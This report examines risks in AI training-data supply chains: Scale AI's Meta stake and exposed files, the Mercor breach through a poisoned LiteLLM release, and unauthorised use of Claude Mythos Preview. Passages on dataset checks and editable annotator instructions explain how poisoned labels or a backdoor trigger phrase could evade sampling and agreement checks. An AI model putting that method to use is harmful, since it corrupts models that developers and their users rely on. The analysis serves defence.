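Annotators may also gather the data themselves. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* reports that seven Outlier workers described searching other people's Instagram and Facebook accounts and tagging individuals by name, along with their locations and friends. Some said the material appeared to include younger users, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*.

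A source familiar with Scale AI's operations replied that the tasks do not involve private accounts and that workers can decline anything that makes them uncomfortable. Neither point addresses whether the people in the photographs agreed. Someone who posts a holiday picture publicly probably does not expect a paid worker to record who is standing next to whom.

In training, a photograph can serve as the question and the worker's tags as the correct answer. A model trained on enough of these pairs may learn to recognise a particular person or guess where someone took a picture. Deleting the post or making the account private does not affect a copy that a supplier has already delivered. The workers did not know exactly what they were helping to build, so it is unclear whether any model learned to recognise people from these tasks.

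### Checking a delivered dataset

A buyer should first ask for proof of title, meaning documents showing that the seller owns the records or has permission to license them. If the records come from a bankrupt company, this could be a court order. If the company is still operating, the buyer should confirm the sale with a senior officer there, using contact details the buyer found independently, because a thief can supply a false reference. The buyer also needs to see the consent terms for any material from the public and any promises the owner made to its customers.

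The next check is to trace a random sample of records to their source. An independent assessor can look up each record in the owner's original system and compare the date, author and text, so the buyer never sees the raw data. If 300 records all match, the share of false records is likely below about 1 percent, by the rule of three. As with environments, a clean sample is poor protection against poisoning. If someone has altered 250 records in a million, a sample of 300 has a 93 percent chance of missing them all.

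The owner can test the cleaning by planting invented names and phone numbers in the records beforehand. The buyer then searches the cleaned files for them. If none of 2,000 planted names survives, the software probably misses fewer than 0.15 percent of names like them. That could still leave up to 150,000 names in an archive with 100 million. The planted names should include nicknames and misspellings, since software that only recognises "Catherine" may miss "Cath".

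Searching for duplicates matters partly because Mercor's payments depend on data volume, which gives an owner a reason to pad an archive. A model is also more likely to memorise a message that is repeated in its training data. Other anomalies can reveal that an archive was falsely described. For example, an office archive with as many messages on Sundays as on Tuesdays may be artificial. A rare phrase that appears in the messages of many unrelated employees could be an email signature or a backdoor trigger.

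A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single letter produces a different string. The cleaner should calculate the fingerprint as soon as the files are finished and send it to the buyer by a separate route, because a hacker who can replace both the files and the fingerprint can make them match. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the files since it was calculated, but it doesn't detect problems introduced earlier. The buyer should also record which fingerprints went into which training run, so that it can later identify the models that used a bad batch.

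Finally, the buyer can quarantine the files for about a month on storage that its training systems cannot read. During that time, the real owner may report a theft, or the broker may discover that it was hacked. In the Spirit case, nearly three months passed between the August agreement and the union's acceptance of better terms. A developer that had trained on the records in the first week could not have applied the later exclusions to its model.

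### What a seller's warranty can repay

A warranty is a promise in a contract that something is true, for example that the seller owns the records or has removed all personal data. If the promise is false, the buyer can claim money for its losses, often up to a limit in the contract. A developer that bought a failed startup's archive for $10,000, with the limit set at the purchase price, can recover at most $10,000, even if replacing the affected model costs millions. By then the startup may no longer exist, so the claim is worth little unless the broker made the same promise. People whose private information is in the data, such as an accountant whose illness is revealed in the startup's chats, are not parties to the contract and would usually have no claim under the warranty.

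Neither compensation nor deleting the files removes the data from the model, because no part of the model holds only one record. Further training can make the model less likely to repeat a passage, and a filter can block known names from its answers, but traces of the information may remain in the weights. The dependable remedy is still to return to a version saved before the dataset was used and retrain without it. If the developer first used the dataset in the second week of a twelve-week run, it has to repeat about eleven weeks of training.

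## Scale AI in 2025: a client's stake, lost customers and exposed documents

A supplier can become a risk when one of its customers buys a stake in it, even if its data is good. On 12 June 2025 Scale AI, which sold annotation to several competing developers, announced a large investment from one of them, Meta. Within a week, reports appeared that Google, OpenAI and xAI were leaving Scale or cutting back their work with it. Later that month, Business Insider found that Scale had left customers' project files open to anyone who had the link.

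### What Meta bought

Published figures for the price of Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale range from $14.3 billion to about $15 billion. The lowest comes from two unnamed sources in RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake*. The often repeated $14.8 billion was circulating by 10 June, before the announcement, in a social media post that appears in The Express Tribune's *Meta to invest $14 billion in Scale AI after lackluster reception*. The best figure is $14.35 billion, from Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale. It implies a valuation of $29.3 billion, which fits the "over $29 billion" that Scale announced, while $14.8 billion would imply $30.2 billion.

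Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and one of RTÉ's sources said that Meta did not plan to take a board seat. Meta maintains that it has no significant influence over Scale's operations. Scale said it would pass the money from the deal on to its shareholders and staff with vested shares.

Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much more capable than people. A source told RTÉ that hiring him was the main reason for the deal. A few other Scale employees went with him. Meta had no board seat of its own at Scale, but Wang kept his, so one of Scale's directors was now a Meta employee. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

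### Which customers left, and when they decided

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17 percent of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Five unnamed sources told Reuters that Google now planned to cut ties. Three of them said Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year, so the Meta deal seems to have led it from gradually diversifying to planning a full break.

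Within a week, OpenAI gave two different answers about whether it would keep working with Scale. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that it would (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). The spokesperson said that this had begun before Meta's purchase, because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide, and that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's needs. Reuters' sources had already said that OpenAI decided to pull back several months earlier, which makes it less likely that the spokesperson was only trying to avoid a public quarrel.

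The evidence about xAI is thinner, since it comes from one unnamed source.

| Customer | On the record | From unnamed sources | Decision before the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Declined to comment | Planned to leave all its key contracts | Partly: it was already looking for other suppliers |
| OpenAI | Confirmed that it was phasing out the work | Relied increasingly on others, including Mercor | Yes, according to OpenAI and Reuters' sources |
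| xAI | Did not respond | Was looking to leave (one source) | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Declined to comment | Was backing away | Unknown |

One person told Platformer that Scale had expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to leave because they feared Meta. If so, Scale presumably accepted their departure as a consequence of the deal.

In July Scale cut 200 full-time jobs, 14 percent of its workforce, according to Benzinga's *Scale AI Slashes 14% Of Workforce After Meta's $14 Billion Investment*. Droege told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly and built up unnecessary bureaucracy. Losing Google's orders would also have left Scale with too many people, but it is unclear how much that contributed to the cuts.

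### What a part-owner could learn

Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, and Reuters' sources said that Meta's rivals feared exposing their research priorities and plans. Even ordinary instructions to annotators can reveal these. Suppose a developer orders 4,000 tasks about Japanese insurance contracts, due within six weeks, and tells annotators to penalise answers that overlook exclusions. A rival that read the order would know what product the developer was preparing, roughly when it might appear, and what the model still did badly. The rival could then buy similar data without running the experiments that showed the developer what data to order.

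In a statement on 18 June 2025, Scale promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, and that Wang would stay out of daily operations (Lennon and Levinson, *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*). The company also said that its conflict rules provided for directors to withdraw from matters where they had a competing interest, that it kept each customer's data separate, and that it met recognised security standards. Two weeks later, Droege said that Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

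These measures protect files better than they protect what people remember. Wang had run Scale until that week and presumably knew a good deal about what its largest customers were buying. He would still know it if he recused himself from later meetings, and the employees who followed him to Meta would also remember what they had learned at Scale. They were still bound by confidentiality, but customers had no practical way to check whether they complied.

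A supplier's ownership can also affect its customers without any leak. If two developers need the same 50 chemists, the supplier has a reason to assign them to the developer that owns nearly half of it. The other developer would notice only that the work it ordered arrived later or was worse.

### Leaving without evidence of misuse

No public evidence shows that Meta obtained a rival's material through Scale. But customers had little reason to wait for such evidence, because misuse would be hard to recognise. If Meta had released a feature that Google was also working on, Google could not have told whether Meta had copied the idea or come up with it independently.

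Leaving was also fairly easy. Two sources told Reuters that the structure of data-labelling contracts would let Google move its work quickly. As an invented example, suppose Google saw a 2 percent chance each year of a leak costing it $1 billion. The expected loss would be $20 million a year, a tenth of what it planned to spend with Scale. If moving the work cost less than that, leaving would make sense even though a leak would probably never happen.

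Friar argued for staying with Scale, saying in Paris that acquisitions will happen and that developers that shut one another out because of them will slow innovation. Her argument is reasonable for a company like OpenAI, which buys from many suppliers, so that each sees only part of its plans, but it is less convincing for a customer that depends on one supplier for a large share of its work.

Customers may also have left because of quality, given the spam in Scale's earlier work for Google. Competitors encouraged them to leave, too. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was now "essential", though Turing, as an independent supplier, stood to benefit from that view. Customers' contracts did not necessarily let them leave, since a change-of-control clause might not cover a non-voting 49 percent stake.

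### The open Google Docs

Business Insider's investigation was about carelessness with documents rather than ownership. Its reporters reviewed 85 Google Docs files containing thousands of pages of project material, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025).

The owner of a Google Docs file can share it with named people or with anyone who has the link, and can let them only read the file or also edit it. People with an open link don't need to sign in. The link contains a long random string that a stranger could hardly guess, but anyone who has it can forward it, and it still works for a contractor who has left the project. Open links are convenient for a supplier with hundreds of workers who come and go, because nobody has to add and remove them one by one, but contractors called Scale's system "incredibly janky".

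The files included at least seven confidential Google manuals about the weaknesses of Bard, the chatbot since renamed Gemini. One weakness was difficulty with complex questions, and the manuals included instructions for contractors on how to address it. Some files still had Google's branding on them, so the code names did not hide Google's identity. The xAI material described at least ten projects, including "Project Xylophone", which had 700 prompts for improving conversation on a wide range of subjects. The Meta material included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive it should sound.

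Meta's own files were open as well, so Scale does not seem to have been favouring its new shareholder. But the open links undermined the promises Scale had made to other customers a week earlier, because recusal and separate systems are of little use if a rival can read the instructions without owning any shares.

Scale also exposed its contractors' personal information. Spreadsheets listed thousands of workers' personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". A fraudster could have posed as Scale, written to a worker about a real dispute and asked for a password. Someone who trades in accounts could have picked out the workers with the best ratings. A worker wrongly marked as a cheat might have lost other work if a future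 client saw the list.

Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it manages. That prevents the same mistake but does not recover copies people had already made. Nobody has reported a breach resulting from the open files, but this is only weak reassurance. Google Docs does not identify visitors who read a file without signing in, so an investigation would have little evidence of who had read them.

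### Why editable instructions are worse than readable ones

Anyone with the link could edit some of the files. It is unclear which ones, and there are no reports of malicious edits. If the editable files included the instructions, an outsider could have altered the training data without labelling anything.

Suppose that 500 annotators each compare 40 pairs of answers a day, and that their instructions tell them to prefer medical answers that mention dangerous side effects. Someone changes the instructions to favor answers that are brief and don't alarm the reader. If the rule applies to 5 percent of the comparisons, the annotators will produce up to 1,000 wrong labels a day, even if all of them are honest and carefully vetted. To submit that many wrong labels directly, an attacker would need 25 annotator accounts that did nothing else.

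The usual quality checks would work badly here. Annotators who all follow the altered rule still get a high agreement score, and the Dawid–Skene method would rate the few who ignored the change as unreliable. Gold questions would reveal the problem only if they tested that rule and the supplier had set the answers before the change.

An attacker who reversed a rule could still be noticed. Annotators who knew the old rule might ask about the new one in the project's chat, and a reviewer at the developer might notice that the labels had changed. A small addition, such as an exception for one unusual phrase, would attract less attention and could plant a backdoor if the phrase also appeared in the prompts. To be sure that it did, the attacker would also have to write some of the prompts.

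If the lists of workers were editable, an outsider could also mark the most careful annotators as cheats or clear someone Scale had caught cheating.

To prevent tampering, the supplier should let annotators read the instructions but not change them, and require a named manager to approve each new version. It should also store the version number with every label, so that if someone tampers with a version, the developer can discard the labels that depended on it and keep the rest.

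### Scale and its competitors by late 2026

Meta still owned 49 percent of Scale in December 2026, without voting rights, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Scale's last confirmed valuation was still the $29 billion from Meta's purchase. In June 2025 Scale had compared Wang, who is also Meta's chief AI officer, to any outside director, but by July 2026 it was calling him chairman of the board. A chairman usually has more influence than other directors over what a board discusses, so Meta's rivals have to put more trust in his recusal.

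The business has shifted towards selling AI applications to companies and governments. After the deal, Droege wrote that Scale was not winding down and would "double down" on applications, which it had been building for years. By September 2025 it had a US Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Former Google Cloud chief operating officer Francis deSouza became chief executive in August 2026. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interprets his appointment as a turn towards business customers. Scale announced an office in Dubai in October, according to Combs (2026), in *Scale AI establishes Dubai office*.

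Scale still offers data to AI developers. When Scale AI (2026) announced deSouza's appointment, it claimed to support model development at "many of the major frontier labs", but it named none. Scale AI's *SACC DC 2026*, a recruitment notice from the same year, lists Meta, Cisco, the Mayo Clinic and the US Army among the company's customers, but none of Meta's main rivals in AI. Some of those rivals may still be customers and prefer not to say so.

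Meta did not rely only on Scale. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a sociologist's blog post on casilli.fr, relays a 2025 TechCrunch report that Meta found some of Scale's data inadequate and turned to Mercor and Surge. Ruben Mayer, a former Scale executive whom Meta had hired to oversee data operations, left within two months. The post also likens the deal to a Ponzi scheme, but its evidence does not support the comparison. Its claim that Meta turned to Mercor is more credible, because Meta was still a Mercor customer in 2026, when it paused the work after Mercor's breach. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta also had its own engineers label data, which annoyed them.

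Scale's competitors claimed immediate gains. Within days of the deal, Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of 2025. Brendan Foody of Mercor described a "huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*. All three had an interest in making Scale's losses look large. Mercor's later growth is better documented. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, compared with Scale's $870 million in the whole of 2024. Some of that growth probably came from business that Scale lost, but demand for expert work and RL environments was rising anyway.

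Customers that moved from Scale to Mercor no longer had a supplier partly owned by their rival Meta, but they still shared a supplier with it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all bought from Mercor, so a hacker who got into its systems could reach material from several of them at once.

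## The Mercor breach of 2026 and the access to Claude Mythos Preview

Hackers broke into Mercor's systems in March 2026 through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source program that Mercor had installed. In April, a small group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group reportedly found the model with the help of data that had leaked from Mercor.

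### How a poisoned package reached Mercor

LiteLLM lets programmers connect their software to more than 100 language models through a single interface. It gets nearly 95 million downloads a month from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Companies often keep the keys to their AI services on the machine that runs LiteLLM, which makes that machine a good target for credential theft.

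The attackers appear to have reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used on their code. Someone had already tampered with Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame weaknesses in their build system. The system didn't hold Trivy to a fixed version, and it ran every step in one shared environment, where the passwords for publishing new releases were permanently stored. The tampered scanner could therefore read those passwords, and the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

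LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the times of these releases, and Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) gives the dates of the intrusion that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March, 10:39 UTC | Attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards |
| About 40 minutes later | PyPI blocks both versions |
| 24 to 30 March | An intruder has access to some of Mercor's systems and downloads data |
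| 30 March | Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claims to have Mercor's data |
| 31 March | News that Mercor has confirmed the breach |
| 25 June | Mercor publishes its findings and starts to notify the people affected |

Other accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says they were blocked at 13:38, three hours after the first release. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version may be affected, so a company should check its records up to that time. Even 40 minutes was long enough to do harm. At 95 million downloads a month, programmers would download about 88,000 copies in that time, although many would have requested an older, safe version.

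The malicious code searched each machine for database passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It could reach companies that automatically installed the newest version of LiteLLM, or that used another package that did. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned its packages. Pinning a clean version of Trivy would also have protected LiteLLM's build system. LiteLLM has since promised to separate its build steps and use publishing credentials that expire. The attack also led to a dispute over LiteLLM's security certificates.

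Mercor has not explained which stolen credential let the intruder in. Its notice describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which sounds more like Trivy. Mercor also claims in the notice that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but by its own dates the intruder had access for up to a week. By 25 March LiteLLM had published a warning advising users to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen and replace it. The access ended on the day Lapsus$ made its claim, so Mercor may have learned from the gang how serious the breach was. In June Mercor listed regular replacement of credentials among the steps it had taken to strengthen its security.

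### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data (Nolan, 2026). Researchers at the security company Wiz believe that Lapsus$ had begun working with TeamPCP, the group that planted the code in LiteLLM, but nobody has shown how Lapsus$ got the data. Mercor (2026) published its own findings on 25 June but did not give a total for the data taken.

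| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by others |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | An intruder downloaded data | About 4 terabytes |
| Contractors | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | 211 gigabytes of candidate records, and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents |
| Customers | "Very limited" impact | Customers' datasets and details of secret projects |
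| Source code | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes, including data from internal systems |

The detailed figures in the right-hand column appear in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's summary of a complaint against Mercor. The complaint took them from public reporting, so they are not independent support for the attackers' claim. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) attributes the figures for the 4 terabytes and the 939 gigabytes of source code to Lapsus$ itself.

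Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The samples suggest that the gang had real material from Mercor, but they don't show how much. Mercor did not immediately answer questions about the gang's claims, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

The theft could be large and still involve only a "very limited subset" of experts. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so 3 terabytes would hold about 9,000 interviews of 20 minutes each, or several times more if Mercor compressed the recordings heavily. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people, which is less than 1 percent of five million.

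The theft could still be serious for those people. Mercor offered them 24 months of credit monitoring and said it had no evidence that anyone had used their data fraudulently. Credit monitoring can reveal a loan that a thief takes out in someone's name, but not an annotator account opened in that name. Anyone who trades in such accounts would value a passport image together with a video of its owner, whose face stays the same even if they replace the passport.

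Mercor says the impact on customers was small because many of them run projects on their own platforms. That would keep much of the finished work out of Mercor's systems, but projects also produce instructions, questions and complaints. TechInformed points out that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools for projects. Even if Mercor lost few customer files, some of them may have revealed a lot.

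### Customers stay and contractors sue

Meta suspended all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other developers began to reconsider theirs, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED. The Next Web reported that by 4 April OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating the breach.

In June Mercor announced that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". This is hard to reconcile with Meta's suspension of work with Mercor, unless Meta had returned by then or Mercor no longer counted it as a frontier lab. Outlook Business's *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays a Bloomberg report from July, still mentions the indefinite suspension and names only OpenAI and Anthropic as continuing customers. Dina's report on Mercor's purchase of Deeptune also names Google as a customer, but not Meta. It is unclear whether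 Meta has resumed work.

Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta's orders. Its annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months to July, partly because it found customers outside the large AI developers. In November investors valued it at $20 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

This growth is weak evidence that the breach did little damage. Customers may have stayed because few other suppliers can find thousands of specialists at short notice, and leaving would not have recovered any stolen data. A hacked supplier can also improve its security, whereas Scale could do nothing about Meta's stake. Customers who switched to a competitor could not be sure that it had escaped the LiteLLM attack. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, yet SANS found that Mercor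 was the first to publicly admit being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

Bindley (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 22 April. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Plaintiffs in one suit also accuse Mercor of practices unrelated to the hack, such as sharing background checks with partners, training AI models on candidates' interviews, and using material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls "speculative claims".

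If the claim about screenshots is true, the monitoring meant to protect customers gave the intruder more to steal, including any customer instructions on the screen.

### The access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco through a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg then reported that outsiders were using it too. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they belonged to a private Discord channel and started using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems as a contractor.

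The group combined this person's credentials with an informed guess about where Anthropic had put the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the group based its guess on how Anthropic had named earlier models, which it had learned from the Mercor data.

Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek account of the Bloomberg report, mentions that the group offered screenshots and live demonstrations as proof. These support the claim that the group used Mythos, but they do not show how it knew Anthropic's naming habits. The link to Mercor therefore rests on the word of Bloomberg's source, although Tom's Hardware reports it as fact. The claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models also rests on that source's word.

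The group reportedly avoided using Mythos for hacking and asked it only for simple things, such as building websites. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to experiment and meant no harm. Tom's Hardware suggests that the group chose harmless tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Both explanations could be right. A less restrained group with the same access could have asked for help with an attack.

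Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of possible unauthorised access through a third party's environment, and that it had found no sign that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This early statement did not confirm that outsiders had used Mythos, and it did not mention Mercor. The access could be dangerous even if Anthropic's own systems were unaffected. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what an attacker could do with it, and someone who can use the model through a contractor does not need to break into Anthropic.

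### How a small detail became useful

Someone who works out a model's name still needs credentials that give access to it. If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's credentials must have given access to more than Anthropic intended, and restricting contractors' access would have been a better defence than keeping the name secret.

The leaked detail may still have saved the group a long search. Anyone sorting Mercor's stolen files by importance would probably have ranked passports and source code first and a customer's naming conventions near the bottom. Mercor could sincerely describe the impact on customers as "very limited" without realising that such a detail would help somebody who already had an account with that customer.

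The group didn't need to know the hackers, since The Decoder describes the leaked information as publicly available. It also didn't need much time, because Lapsus$ made its claim on 30 March and the group was using Mythos in April. People who spend their free time looking for unreleased models might have found this one anyway. But a developer whose supplier has lost data should, in addition to changing passwords, list the project names, server addresses and staff contacts that the supplier knew, change what it can, and watch for anyone trying to use the rest.

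### Rivals that share a supplier

The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as Mercor customers a few months before the breach. A thief who steals instructions from all three can compare them to see which problems all three companies find hard, and which company has a better way to train for them. A supplier to several rivals is therefore a more valuable target than any one customer's project. Mercor's purchases of failed companies' records make it an even more valuable target.

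Lapsus$ allegedly offered the stolen data for $1 million and was willing to sell it more than once. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor was then paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. He also says that nobody outside knows how much annotated data or how many training methods the files contained. If the files contained the work of many projects, a buyer would have paid a tiny fraction of what it cost to produce.

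Dividing the work among more suppliers is only a partial solution. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, independent of the others. A developer that uses one supplier has a 5 percent chance of losing everything it shared. If it divides the same work equally among four, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 19 percent, but each breach exposes only a quarter of the work, so the average loss is the same.

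Dividing work among suppliers helps if a thief would need most of it to understand the developer's plans, but it increases the risk if any one supplier knows enough to do harm, as with Anthropic's naming conventions. A developer should therefore divide up its training methods and withhold details that no supplier needs. Suppliers that all run the same version of LiteLLM also share a risk, because one poisoned release could reach all of them at once.

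Customers' secrets can also move between suppliers without a hack. Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. Some were about Scale's strategy for a large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). The allegation comes from a competitor, but if it is true, documents about that customer reached a company it may never have hired.

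### Mercor's plans in Asia

In November 2026 two people familiar with Mercor's plans told The Information that the company would open an office in Asia in 2027. Mercor wants more customers in the region, including Chinese AI model developers, according to the article, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

American customers have an obvious reason to worry that their methods could reach Chinese competitors. A salesperson who remembered what American developers keep ordering could recommend the same to a Chinese developer without copying any files. Kannegieter also considers specialised expert data an important part of the American lead in AI. If he is right, even new data containing no company's secrets would help Chinese developers catch up.

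However, the plan has an ordinary commercial explanation. Mercor gets most of its revenue from a few large AI developers, and each new customer makes it less dependent on them. A radiologist's skill at reading X-rays does not belong to OpenAI, and Mercor can sell it to others without revealing anything about OpenAI's models. Chinese developers may already be able to buy similar work from Surge. Mercor would also risk most of its income if its American customers caught it passing on their methods.

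The commercial explanation is more plausible than any intention to share secrets, but Mercor's data was breached in March without any such intention. American customers should ask what staff in the new office will be able to access. If Mercor gives the office its own staff, project files and Slack workspace, the added risk is probably small. If the office shares these with the American business, more people will be able to read American customers' instructions, and the local government may be able to force some of them to hand the instructions over, depending on the country.

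## What annotators can see, and secure places to work

Even if nobody hacks a supplier, its annotators see whatever they label. This has included a woman on a toilet, chatbot users' phone numbers and people having sex. A few annotators have copied such material, and others have described it to journalists.

### Images from robot vacuums

*Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* (Guo, 2022) revealed that gig workers in Venezuela had posted pictures from inside people's homes to online forums in the autumn of 2020. The pictures came from test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Guo told Marketplace that the robots sent the pictures to iRobot's servers, and that the company passed them to suppliers whose annotators labelled objects so that the vacuums could learn to recognise obstacles. HotHardware reported that one of these suppliers, Scale AI, received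 more than two million images.

The workers shared at least 15 images in groups where they talked about their jobs. One showed a minor. Guo's magazine knows about these 15 only because someone gave it screenshots, so the workers may have shared more.

iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, stressed that the people in the images were paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not customers. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examines an agreement that testers signed between 2019 and 2022. It let iRobot use their images for machine learning and promised that iRobot would vet outside companies and bind them to confidentiality. It did not mention that people would look at the images. Igor, a tester who works in IT for a bank, had understood this anyway and thought iRobot's disclosure responsible. He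 objected to the weak controls "that allowed a contractor to export the data".

Each tester also signed on behalf of everyone else in the home. iRobot encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms where the robot worked, but that is hard to do for weeks in a family home.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale after the magazine asked about the images, and says it notified the people who appeared in them. It did not answer when asked whether it would notify other testers. It also said that the workers had broken a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *Intimate Photos By Roomba Vacuums Leaked Online*. That may be true, but it is little help to the woman in the picture.

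### Conversations with Meta's chatbot

In 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contractors who had read real conversations with Meta's chatbot to improve it, working through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and hobbies, and that two saw selfies users had sent to the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reports that the contractors found unredacted personal data more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley clients. Four accounts are too few to establish how common this was, but the chatbot had a billion monthly users, so even a small share of its conversations would contain a lot of private information.

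Meta relies on its privacy policy and AI terms for permission. In a statement printed by Fortune China (2025), a spokesperson said that Meta deliberately limits the personal information contractors can see and has procedures for handling what remains. But on projects that personalise the chatbot, contractors may see certain personal details. This is hard to avoid, because a contractor cannot judge whether the chatbot correctly remembered a user's daughter without knowing about her. Still, someone who types a phone number into a chatbot probably doesn't expect a stranger to read it, even if the terms allow it.

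### Footage from Meta's glasses

Meta sells glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. When the wearer says "Hey Meta, translate this menu", the glasses take a picture for the AI to interpret. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, were labelling such pictures and videos to train Meta's AI.

The workers described people undressing, having sex and handling bank details. One said of the people who had filmed themselves, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Business Standard, 2026). UploadVR explains that this can happen because the glasses sometimes mistake other sounds for "Hey Meta" and take a picture the wearer did not want, and because a feature called Live AI can also capture video. Some workers told the newspapers that faces were sometimes visible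 when they should have been blurred (Los Angeles Times, *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users' consent, lawsuit claims*, 2026).

Reports conflict on what wearers had agreed to. In March, Fortune (2026) described them as users who had opted in to sharing data for training. But according to The Decoder, the assistant automatically processes speech, text and images under its terms of service, wearers cannot turn this off, and Meta can share the data with third parties. Meta later introduced an opt-out, which fits The Decoder's account better, since Meta would hardly have needed one if only volunteers had been taking part.

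Bystanders had not agreed to anything. Meta often cites the small white light that warns them when its glasses are recording. But on newer models, the light stays off when the wearer asks the AI about something in view, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters*. Meta has long said it does not train on the photos wearers take for themselves, so the pictures most likely to reach an annotator are the ones that newer glasses take without the warning light.

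Less than two months after the Swedish reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama, saying that Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Kimani (2026), in *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, reports that Sama tried and failed to persuade Meta to stay, then announced 1,108 redundancies on 16 April. Ending the contract doesn't prevent Meta from sending footage to another supplier.

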